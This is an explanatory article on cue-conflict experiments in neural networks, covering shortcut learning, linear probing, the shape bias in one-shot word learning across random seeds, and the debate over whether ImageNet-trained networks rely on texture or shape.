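# Cue-conflict experiments: which of two equally predictive features a neural network learns to use

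## What a cue-conflict experiment is and what it can show

A cue-conflict experiment tests which features of an input a neural network uses to produce an answer. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights, and training changes the weights until the program's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Usually, several features of the examples go together with the label. Most bananas in a set of fruit photographs are yellow and curved, so a network could identify them by colour, shape or a mixture of the two. Researchers call such features cues. In a cue-conflict experiment, they build inputs whose cues point to different labels, such as a strawberry-red banana, and record which label the network gives. They have applied the method to image classifiers, language models and agents that learn from reward.

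The smallest case has two colours and two shapes. Suppose a researcher trains a network only on red circles labelled A and blue squares labelled B. Colour and shape each predict the label perfectly, so the training set is fully confounded. Training fixes the answer for two of the four possible kinds of image, which leaves four ways to label the other two, red squares and blue circles.

| Rule | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
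|---|---|---|---|---|
| A if red | A | B | A | B |
| A if circular | A | B | B | A |
| A only if red and circular | A | B | B | B |
| A if red or circular | A | B | A | A |

Training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, can reach the same minimum under all four rules, so it cannot distinguish them. An ordinary accuracy test cannot either. Engineers usually test on a random held-back part of their data, which here contains only red circles and blue squares, like the training data. Every rule in the table scores 100% on those images. The rules differ only on red squares and blue circles, the conflict items.

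Training data in which the cues always agree don't determine how a network answers when they conflict. Write c = +1 for red and −1 for blue, and s = +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Suppose a simple network computes the score w₁c + w₂s and outputs A whenever the score is positive. On every training image c equals s, so the score is (w₁ + w₂)c. Gradient descent, the standard procedure that moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, then changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their sum grows but their difference stays constant. On a conflict item s equals −c, so the score is (w₁ − w₂)c and the answer depends on that difference, which the random starting weights set. In real networks the two cues are seldom so evenly matched. Colour may fill more pixels than the outline does, or take less computation to read, and the weights that process it then grow faster.

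In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) call the training images the diagonal of the grid of colours and shapes, and score a network over the whole grid once for each cue. They prove that a network with a perfect score on one cue must score exactly 1/L on every other cue, where L is the number of classes. The colour rule above therefore scores 100% for colour and 50% for shape, because the cues agree on half the cells. The rule that requires both red and circular scores 75% for each cue. A network that guesses on conflict items also averages 75% for each, so a researcher has to look at the answers cell by cell to tell it apart from the red-and-circular rule.

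### Shortcuts, and a story about rats

A network takes a shortcut when it learns a cue that works in training but differs from the one its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reviews such cases across machine learning and defines a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on the training data and on ordinary test data but fails once conditions change. In the paper's own demonstration, a small three-layer network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore have used at least three cues: shape, number of white pixels, or location. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. The paper adds that a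 convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have taken this shortcut. The cue a network learns therefore depends on both the data and the architecture. Shape is the intended cue because the people who set the task chose it, and nothing in the training images marks it as the right answer.

The review also includes an anecdote from animal research. Rats learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which surprised the experimenters because the rat retina supports at best crude colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and their apparent colour discrimination disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The anecdote comes from a personal communication to one of the review's authors in the early 1990s, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates a difficulty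 that the red-circle example does not show. A conflict test can separate only the cues that someone has identified, and these experimenters had considered colour but not the odour that varied with it.

The same ambiguity arises for agents that learn goals from reward. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent will pursue when they conflict, as when a maze agent has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls the unintended goal a proxy goal. An agent that learns a proxy goal may keep all its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

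### Three designs

The red circles and blue squares illustrate the cleanest design, in which a network is trained on a fully confounded set and then tested on conflict items. Because both cues predict the labels equally well, a consistent preference must come from something else, such as the architecture, the training procedure or the way the images present each cue. Researchers can vary these one at a time and see whether the preference changes, which allows them to make causal claims. But a result that "networks prefer colour to shape" applies only to the colours and shapes in the images, and a paler red or a bolder outline might reverse it.

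Many well-known results come from a different design, in which researchers take a network already trained on natural data and show it conflict items, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. This shows how the trained network treats such images, but not why. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, note that the statistical relations between image features and labels are unknown and uncontrolled in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in much of this work. If texture identifies the objects in photographs more reliably than outline does, a network that follows texture is using the better cue. If the two are equally reliable, the preference comes from the network or its training. The test on conflict items can't distinguish these cases because it gives the same result in both.

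Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise a second objection. A cue can win a conflict because it is more salient in the composite picture, and a network can depend heavily in normal images on a cue that loses the conflict. They propose suppressing one cue at a time and measuring how far accuracy falls, which is roughly what the rat experimenters did with odour. The objection is fair, but suppression measures something somewhat different, namely how much a network loses without a cue rather than which cue prevails when two disagree. On a fully confounded set, a network that uses both cues might lose little accuracy when either is removed.

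In the remaining design, researchers deliberately make the cues unequally reliable. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) does this by giving each training image an object class and a texture class that match with probability p. At p = 1, the cues are fully confounded. Below that, some training images have conflicting cues and are labeled by object class. Researchers can then test how much reliability a network gives up to use an easier cue.

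A network's choices on conflict items should be compared with those of an optimal classifier given the same evidence. Suppose shape gives the right label nine times in ten and colour eight times in ten, with two equally common classes and independent errors. On a conflict item, shape is right and colour wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the reverse holds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The odds therefore favour shape by 9 to 4, and the optimal classifier always follows it. A network that follows colour gets 80% accuracy instead of 90%. The calculation is harder when cues vary by degree and correlate with each other, because some use of the weaker cue is then optimal. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) handles this by computing the optimal classifier for each artificial dataset, and defines shortcut bias as the network's reliance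 on the weaker cue minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

Scores from all three designs need careful interpretation. For images, the usual score is shape bias, the number of conflict items that a network answers by shape divided by the number it answers by either shape or texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% of its answers correct by shape and 2% by texture gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%, although the first barely recognises anything. They also object to the common practice of counting only a short list of labels. If a network's top answer is "rabbit" but the list contains only "cat" and "dog", the score treats the network's preferred label from the list as its top answer. Reporting the rate for each cue separately, over all labels, avoids both problems.

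### Predictivity, availability and the seed

Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label in the training data. A cue with predictivity 0.9 is right nine times in ten. Predictivity is a property of the data, so computing it doesn't require training a network.

Hermann and colleagues introduced the term "availability" for whatever makes a network use a cue more than its predictivity justifies, such as a large area in the image or a simple encoding. Explaining a network's preference for a cue by its availability is circular if the preference is the only evidence that the cue is available. The term is useful when researchers directly manipulate a suspected source of availability, for example by enlarging one object in the image, and check whether the network's answers shift as predicted.

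The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different networks, and in the toy network above the seed alone determines how conflict items are classified. Averages can hide this. If twenty networks classify conflict items by colour half the time overall, each may do so on about half the items, or ten may always use colour and ten always shape. Telling these cases apart requires results for each seed.

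### What a network contains and what it uses

Decodability is how accurately a simple classifier can identify a cue from a network's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from an input. To measure it, a researcher freezes the trained network, runs a few thousand images through it and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a separate classifier, called a linear probe, to predict each object's colour from those numbers alone. For each colour, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, and it picks the colour with the highest sum. Its accuracy on new images, compared with chance, is the decodability of colour at that layer.

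Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might learn the task itself, and its accuracy would then reflect its own abilities rather than what the network represents. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes two further safeguards. One is to probe a network with random weights, since even random layers pass on a good deal of information about the input. The other is to train the probe on randomised labels, which it can get right only by memorising them.

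Extractability is a related measure of how little effort or data a probe needs to recover the cue. A probe might reach 95% accuracy on two cues but need fifty examples for one and five thousand for the other. The cues would be equally decodable, but the first would be more extractable. One way to measure the difference is minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

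Neither quantity shows that the network uses the cue. The probe is a separately trained program, and its success shows that the activations contain information about shape, whether or not the network's later layers use it. A network could sort every red square and blue circle by colour while a probe reads shape from its middle layers almost without error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, describes some such information as a leftover from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

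Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this directly with language. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one group of networks, they used only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still distinguished past from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and did about as well as on networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors, lists of numbers for each word that the networks inherited from earlier training on other text. With random starting word vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, which was still above chance even though the networks had little apparent reason to keep information about tense.

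*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) intervenes directly on a language model's activations. It splits them into many features and sorts these by whether a probe uses them and whether the model's true-or-false answer depends on them. Deleting features that the probe and the model share flipped the model's answers far more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe used. Deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

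A network can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each, as it counts objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the patches that contained objects, but those patches had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the object patches did influence the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a cue. Conflict items avoid this problem because they test the network's output, but they show only which cue the output follows. A cue that the output never follows may still be present in earlier layers.

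## Shape or colour in one-shot word learning, across random seeds

A single labelled example is the smallest fully confounded training set. If an adult holds up a blue wooden toy and calls it a "dax", the word might depend on the toy's colour, shape, size or material, and one example is not enough to tell which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated the problem with a linguist who hears the word "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and cannot tell whether it refers to rabbits, animals or white things. Children still learn words from very few examples, and psychologists have studied which property they use.

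Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published the classic experiment in 1988. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog* describes a session in which researchers showed a three-year-old a blue, U-shaped wooden toy, called it a dax, and then brought out seven more toys. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the dax in size and texture but not in shape. *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, a review that Smith co-wrote with Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, reports that by about the age of two, children consistently gave the new name to the object of the same shape rather than to objects of the same material or size. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias. The review concedes that the early samples were too small by today's standards and that results vary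 with how researchers ask the question. But *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, found a robust overall effect.

### The same test for image classifiers

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted the test to networks trained to classify photographs. The 1988 test used toys that varied in size, material and shape, and the new version set shape against colour.

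In one-shot learning, a network gets only one labelled example of each new class. It receives a small group of labelled images, the support set, and has to give one of their labels to a new image, the probe. In every support set, Ritter and colleagues paired a shape match, which had the probe's shape in a different colour, with a colour match, which had the probe's colour in a different shape. In one triple, the probe was a silver tuning fork, the shape match a black tuning fork and the colour match a silver guitar capo. A network that gives the silver fork the black fork's label has answered by shape. (One passage of their paper swaps the two definitions, but the example images and the tuning-fork triple make the intended meaning clear.) Shape bias here is the share of triples that the network answers by shape.

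The researchers tested two kinds of model. They built the simpler one from Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For any image x, the last layer before Inception's output computes a list of numbers h(x), the image's features. The model measures the distance d between the probe's features and those of each support image, and copies the label of the nearest:

label of probe = label of the support image xᵢ with the smallest d(h(xᵢ), h(probe))

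This method requires no further training and labels 87.6% of probes correctly on ordinary one-shot tests made from ImageNet. On a conflict triple, the answer shows which cue has more influence on the distances between feature lists. Inception's output layer may weight the same features differently, so the test doesn't directly show which cue Inception uses to classify the object in a photograph.

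Matching Networks, an architecture designed for one-shot learning, add a trained component on top of Inception's features. A Matching Network encodes each support image in the context of the rest of the set and computes a similarity sᵢ between each one and the probe. It gives each image a weight, e^sᵢ divided by the sum of e^sⱼ over all the support images, and predicts the label with the most weight. During training, the researchers randomly reassigned the labels to classes after every update, so the network had to use the support set to match labels to objects and couldn't rely on memorised pairings. It reached 93.2% accuracy on ordinary one-shot tests.

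Ritter and colleagues used two sets of triples. Linda Smith supplied the first, photographs of objects from earlier shape-bias experiments at Indiana University. Its 50 triples come from 10 sets of objects, each shown on 5 backgrounds. One of the researchers assembled the second set from Google Image Search. It has 30 triples of real objects on white backgrounds, with probes chosen because they were unlikely to appear in ImageNet.

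The Inception model had a shape bias of 0.68 on the laboratory objects and 0.97 on the real-world ones. The Matching Network scored 0.70 and 1.0, respectively. The models differed by only one triple on each set (34 versus 35 out of 50, and 29 versus 30 out of 30).

The gap between the two sets is much larger. Ritter and colleagues attribute it to the images, since the laboratory set has more varied backgrounds and the real-world set more varied objects. The real-world triples may also favour shape somewhat. A black tuning fork and a silver one have the same parts and are the same kind of object, as well as sharing an outline, whereas a capo that matches one of them in colour has little else in common with either. The scores compare shape only with colour, so a network that follows shape here might still follow texture over shape, which is a separate comparison in networks trained on photographs.

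### How far the seeds differ

Fifteen Inception networks that differed only in their random seed varied in how strongly they preferred shape. At the start of training, their shape bias averaged 0.448 on the laboratory objects (standard deviation 0.0835) and 0.593 on the real-world objects (standard deviation 0.073). By the end, the averages were 0.628 (standard deviation 0.049) and 0.958 (standard deviation 0.037). A shape bias appeared long before the networks had finished learning.

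All 15 networks classified ImageNet photographs almost equally well. The correlation between a network's accuracy and its shape bias was 0.15 on the laboratory objects and −0.06 on the real-world ones, and neither differed reliably from zero. Ritter and colleagues concluded that networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how strongly they favour shape. The near-identical accuracy supports this better than the correlations do, because accuracy hardly varied and, with 15 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to pass the usual one-tailed significance test.

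It is harder to tell whether the networks differ in a general preference for shape, because each score rests on so few triples. The standard deviation of 0.049 corresponds to about two and a half triples out of 50, and 0.037 to about one out of 30. Differences that small could arise even if all the networks had the same overall preference. A new seed changes many details of a network's features, and in some triples the shape match and the colour match may be so nearly tied that these details decide which one the network chooses.

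The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much spread this kind of noise could produce. Suppose that a randomly seeded network answers triple i by shape with probability pᵢ, independently of its answers on other triples. With n triples, the standard deviation of the shape bias is then √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/n. For a given average p, this is largest when every pᵢ equals p, which gives √(p(1 − p)/n). The result is 0.068 for p = 0.628 and n = 50, and 0.037 for p = 0.958 and n = 30.

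| Triples and stage of training | Average shape bias | Reported standard deviation | Largest standard deviation from independent triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory objects, start | 0.448 | 0.0835 | 0.070 |
| Laboratory objects, end | 0.628 | 0.049 | 0.068 |
| Real-world objects, start | 0.593 | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| Real-world objects, end | 0.958 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

At the end of training, neither reported spread exceeds what independent noise could produce. The spread of 0.049 on the laboratory objects could arise if all seeds made the same choice on 26 triples and each chose between shape and colour at random, with equal probability, on the other 24. If the shared choice were shape on 19 or 20 of the 26, the average would also be close to the reported one. In that case, no network would be more shape-biased than another in any general sense, and a new set of 50 triples would put the 15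 networks in a different order.

The spread on the laboratory objects at the start of training, 0.0835, is the only one above its limit, which is 0.070 in this case. This is weak evidence of a real difference between networks, because a standard deviation estimated from 15 networks has a margin of error of about a fifth, enough to account for the excess.

The limit is also too low for the laboratory set, because the 50 triples aren't independent. They show 10 sets of objects on 5 backgrounds, and a network that answers by shape for an object on one background will probably do so on the others. If the background made no difference, there would be only 10 independent tests, and noise could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.153. A single object could account for the whole reported spread. If half the seeds answered by shape for that object on all five backgrounds, half answered by colour,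 and every seed agreed on the other objects, the standard deviation would be 0.05.

Networks trained from different seeds could still differ in their general preference for shape or colour. If nearly all the triples are clear-cut, noise would explain little of the reported spread. Settling the matter would require the individual answers, which would show whether a network that favours shape on half of the objects also favours it on the other half. A test on several hundred different objects would also help. With 300 independent triples, noise would be at most about 0.03, so a larger spread would point to a real difference.

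Ritter and colleagues also trained 45 Matching Networks on top of Inception networks and found that each had about the same shape bias as the Inception network beneath it. The paired scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.167), and the Matching Networks' bias stayed constant throughout their own training. The result shows that a bias passes from one component of a system to the next, which is useful to know for anyone who builds on a pretrained network. It doesn't show that the bias would carry over to new objects, because the Matching Networks received their features from Inception and were tested on the same triples. If a particular seed happened to place one silver object close to another in Inception's feature space, the Matching Network would have the same quirk.

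Shape bias also fluctuated by up to three standard deviations within single training runs, so a network's final score depends partly on when training stopped. Ritter and colleagues suggest that engineers who want more or less shape bias could choose among seeds or choose when to stop training. Their example is a fruit classifier, which may need colour more than shape. But engineers who chose using a set of 50 triples could easily pick a network that happened to do well on those triples, and the advantage might disappear on real fruit.

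### Where the shape bias comes from

Ritter and colleagues attributed the average preference for shape partly to the architecture and partly to ImageNet's labels. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) argued that the labels were the more likely cause, based on an experiment closer to the original test on children. They trained an agent in a simulated 3D room. In each episode, the agent saw two objects and a one-word instruction, and it earned 10 points for bumping into the right object and lost 10 for bumping into the wrong one. Some words named shapes and others named colours. The agent also learned words like "dax", which always referred to a black pencil. Neither pencils nor the colour black appeared in any other context, so shape and colour were fully confounded for that word.

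The researchers then asked for a dax in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork. Blue and forks were both new to the agent, so it could not rule out either object as one it already had a word for. Its choice depended on the other words it had learned. An agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour, as expected, and picked the black fork. An agent that had learned eight of each also tended to choose by colour. Hill and colleagues found a notable shape bias only after they trained an agent on 20 shape words and no colour words.

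Hill and colleagues suggest that the even vocabulary led to a colour bias because the agent receives colour directly, as the red, green and blue values of each pixel, but has to compute shape. They also point out that ImageNet has many more categories based on shape than on colour, so training on it encourages a network to represent shape. The experiment shows that convolutional networks don't favour shape after every kind of training. It can't show how much agents that differ only in their random seed vary, because Hill and colleagues ran 16 copies of the agent with different training settings and reported the best five.

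In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) simplified the problem further, with no navigation or photographs. They modelled their experiment on a study in which Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-old children four made-up names over seven weeks. Each name applied to objects of the same shape but different colours and materials. Afterwards, these children also extended other new names to objects of the same shape, while children who had not had the lessons did not.

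Feinman and Lake's smallest network took 60 binary inputs, 20 each for an object's shape, colour and texture. It had one hidden layer of 30 units and learned to name each object. The researchers assigned names by shape and shuffled colours and textures at random among the objects. The training data therefore favoured one cue, whereas the examples of "dax" in Hill and colleagues' experiment did not. Feinman and Lake tested whether the network would apply what it had learned to objects whose shape, colour and texture were all new.

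The researchers showed the network a new object and three candidates, each of which matched it in only one property: shape, colour or texture. The network's choice was the candidate whose hidden-layer activations were most similar to the new object's. Before training, the network chose by shape 35% of the time, by colour 33% and by texture 32%, close to the one-third expected by chance. After training on 12 objects, three from each of four categories, it chose by shape in 80% of 1,000 trials. With 12 objects from two categories, six from each, the figure was 71%.

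A small convolutional network needed more data when the objects were images of coloured polygons. It reached 75% with six examples of each of eight categories and 70% with twelve examples of each of four, which is 48 images in both cases. These figures aren't directly comparable with Inception's 0.68, because Ritter and colleagues offered only two candidates, so chance was one half. Feinman and Lake do compare the amounts of data, since Inception learned from about 1,200 images in each of 1,000 categories.

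Feinman and Lake also repeated the experiment with names that followed colour. The network then chose by colour 73% of the time after seeing three examples of each of two categories, or six images. Colour needed an eighth as much data as shape, in the same network and on the same kind of image. Their explanation is that a network can identify a colour from one pixel but must combine many pixels to identify a shape. This is some of the most direct evidence that colour is the more available cue in simple images, because each network had only one cue that predicted the names and they measured how soon the network learned that cue.

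The comparison still depends on how the images present each cue. When the researchers drew the textures in the ordinary colour channels, even an untrained network chose by shape. To avoid this initial bias toward shape, they put texture in a separate fourth channel. The untrained network then chose by shape 38% of the time, by colour 42% and by texture 20%.

With 1,000 trials per test, these scores contain much less item-level noise than those from 50 triples. However, each score averages ten networks with different seeds, and Feinman and Lake don't report how much the ten differed. In their last experiment, which gives some information about individual networks, they trained 20 convolutional networks, each with its own seed, to name the shape, colour and texture of every object. To imitate the proportions in young children's vocabularies, they used 36 shape names, 12 colour names and 12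 texture names, and made errors on shape names count for 60% of the training loss. At regular intervals, they counted how many shape names each network had mastered and measured how often it chose by shape in a 500-trial test with new objects.

The networks that came to choose by shape more often also learned shape names faster. The correlation between the two kinds of growth was 0.76 across the 20 networks, and 0.81 in the study of eight children on which Feinman and Lake based the analysis. Noise from the choice of test objects probably doesn't explain the correlation, because it should be unrelated to a network's progress on its training images. The 20 networks therefore seem to have differed in something more general than their answers to particular items.

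That difference may just reflect how fast each network learned. A seed that helps a network form useful features early would improve both its vocabulary and its score on the shape test, without either causing the other. Each network could also learn from the labels which words went with shape and which with colour, so the seed never determined which of two equally predictive cues a network used.

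## Texture or shape in networks trained on photographs

Ritter and colleagues found that their networks mostly chose shape over colour. Texture competed more strongly with shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The networks usually answered "elephant", whereas people answered "cat". These images have become the standard test of shape against texture, although later researchers dispute how fairly they present the two cues and what scores on the test measure.

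### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues made the conflict images by style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the texture of another. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until a pretrained network's activations resemble those for the first picture, which preserves the outlines. The same adjustments also make the correlations between the network's features resemble those for the second picture, which reproduces the texture.

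The researchers used 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car, clock and bottle. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and the textures from 48 other images. For animals, the texture image was usually a patch of skin or fur. Manufactured objects often have no distinctive surface, so a "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only source images that all four networks in the test classified correctly. They then made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, both cues belonged to the same category, which left 1,200 conflict items.

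Ten people classified the full set. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds (the main text gives 300, but the trial length in the appendix fits only 200), followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. They were told to choose the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories.

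With S answers by shape and T by texture, shape bias is S / (S + T).

| Who or what classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 81% |

GoogLeNet is the first version of Inception, the family of networks that preferred shape to colour in the one-shot tests.

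The last row comes from a second experiment, in which Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of one of 79,434 paintings, chosen at random. They used a different style-transfer method from the one that produced the test images. The repainting mostly preserved outlines, but texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, learned to classify mainly by shape when trained on these images.

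### What the ratio leaves out

Because the ratio ignores answers that match neither cue, it can hide large differences in accuracy, as Kim and colleagues pointed out. It can also rise without any gain in shape recognition. Suppose three networks each classify 100 conflict items:

| Network | By shape | By texture | By neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Q | 2 | 6 | 92 | 0.25 |
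| R | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.50 |

P and Q have the same score despite their very different accuracy. R classifies no more images by shape than P does, but its score is twice as high because it recognises fewer textures.

Both problems occur in real networks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared two copies of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The copy trained on ImageNet labels classified 17.5% of the images by shape and 41.2% by texture, a shape bias of 29.8%. The other copy, which learned its features by grouping altered versions of the same photograph, classified 12.6% by shape and 29.5% by texture, a shape bias of 29.9%.

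They also trained a ResNet-50 to predict how far each image had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on labels. Nearly all of the difference came from texture answers, which made up 29.8% of its responses, against 48.2% for the network trained on labels. Shape answers were only slightly more common, at 14.2% against 13.5%.

### Augmentation, objective and architecture

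Hermann and colleagues first checked whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape. They trained networks directly on conflict images, using either the shape or the texture as the label. One set of images contained Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter. The two cues differ only in scale, so neither is inherently harder to identify. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and less training to do so. The researchers concluded that the texture bias comes more from training on ImageNet than from the networks' design.

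They then varied the training on ImageNet and measured shape bias on the 2018 images.

| What changed | Comparison | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | ResNet-50, random crops or centre crops | 19.5% → 28.4% |
| Image alterations | ResNet-50, none or colour distortion, blur and noise | 19.5% → 36.1% |
| Both, made stronger, with longer training | ResNet-50 | 19.5% → 62.2% |
| Objective | ResNet-50, labels or rotation | 21.9% → 32.3% |
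| Objective, with the same alterations | ResNet-50, labels or SimCLR | 40.4% → 37.0% |
| Architecture | ResNet-50 or AlexNet, labels | 21.9% → 29.8% |
| Architecture | ResNet-50, convolution or local attention | 23.2% → 20.2% |

Data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety, had the largest effect. Standard training uses a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. The crop often cuts through an object's outline but leaves its texture intact. Centre crops keep more of the outline, and they raised the shape bias of all four architectures that Hermann and colleagues tried. Colour distortion, blur and noise make surface appearance less dependable, and their effects added up. With all of these changes, the network's shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% and its texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%, so this increase in shape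 bias reflects a real gain in shape recognition. But ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

SimCLR trains a network without labels by rewarding similar activations for altered copies of the same image. The resulting network had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary network trained on labels. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's image alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations explain the difference better than the training objective does.

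Architecture had a modest effect. Replacing convolution with attention, an operation that weights nearby positions according to their content, made little difference. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, no better as a group than ordinary networks.

The texture-biased networks still encoded shape. A linear probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape category of the conflict images with 77.9% accuracy and the texture category with 65.6% (chance was 6.25%). At the corresponding layer of ResNet-50, accuracy was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to decode in layers closer to the output. AlexNet classified the images mostly by texture even though shape was easier to decode from its convolutional layers, a mismatch that recurs in other experiments.

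### How well each cue predicts ImageNet labels

None of these experiments is known to compare equally predictive cues, because we don't know how well shape and texture each predict ImageNet labels. For some labels, texture may well be the better cue. ImageNet has many dog breeds, for example, and breeds with similar outlines may differ mainly in their coats.

Results from Geirhos and colleagues give a lower bound on how much information each cue carries. They tested BagNets, networks that can combine evidence from many small squares of an image but cannot use the spatial relations between distant parts. A BagNet's top five guesses included the correct ImageNet label 70.0% of the time with squares 9 pixels wide, and 86.4% of the time with squares 33 pixels wide. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on the stylized images, which have lost their original textures, reached 79.0%. These figures are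 lower bounds because a better network might extract more from the same information. The small squares also contain colour and fragments of outline, so they do not isolate texture.

The training changes that increased shape bias probably worked partly by altering these unknown reliabilities. Stylizing the photographs makes texture useless for predicting the label, and random cropping makes the outline less reliable. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images shows that the architecture can learn to classify by shape when texture doesn't help. It doesn't show which cue the network would learn to use if both predicted the label equally well. Testing that requires artificial images such as the Trifeature set.

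### Suppressing one cue at a time

Besides their general point about salience, Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the 2018 images. First, the texture images contain colour and local shape as well as texture. For example, parts of a chair remain visible in a "chair texture". Second, style transfer spreads the texture across the background as well as the object, which strengthens the signal for the texture category because a convolutional network pools evidence from the whole image. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to choose by shape.

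In a control experiment in the 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouettes of objects with texture and left the background white. People still favoured shape, and the networks' texture bias was less pronounced than with style transfer, which lends some support to the background objection. The researchers considered the silhouette images harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less clearly.

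For their suppression test, Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories, mostly images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. To disrupt the overall outline, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task with written category names in place of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

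| | Overall outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

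The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when shuffling pieces of the images broke up local shapes than when the texture was smoothed. If it relied mainly on texture, shuffling should have done little harm, since the pieces keep their texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture, and that older ones rely heavily on local shape. Modern training considerably reduces that reliance in the same architecture. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

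The comparison between columns is less reliable than it appears because the alterations differ in strength. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the original texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have lowered the network's performance more. They report similar patterns with a stronger blur in their tests across different kinds of images, which partly addresses this concern.

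Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To estimate their effect, the researchers drew the edges of the shuffled pieces onto intact photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, these lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, while shuffling reduced it to 7%. The lines therefore explain some of the loss attributed to local shape, but shuffling clearly reduces accuracy further.

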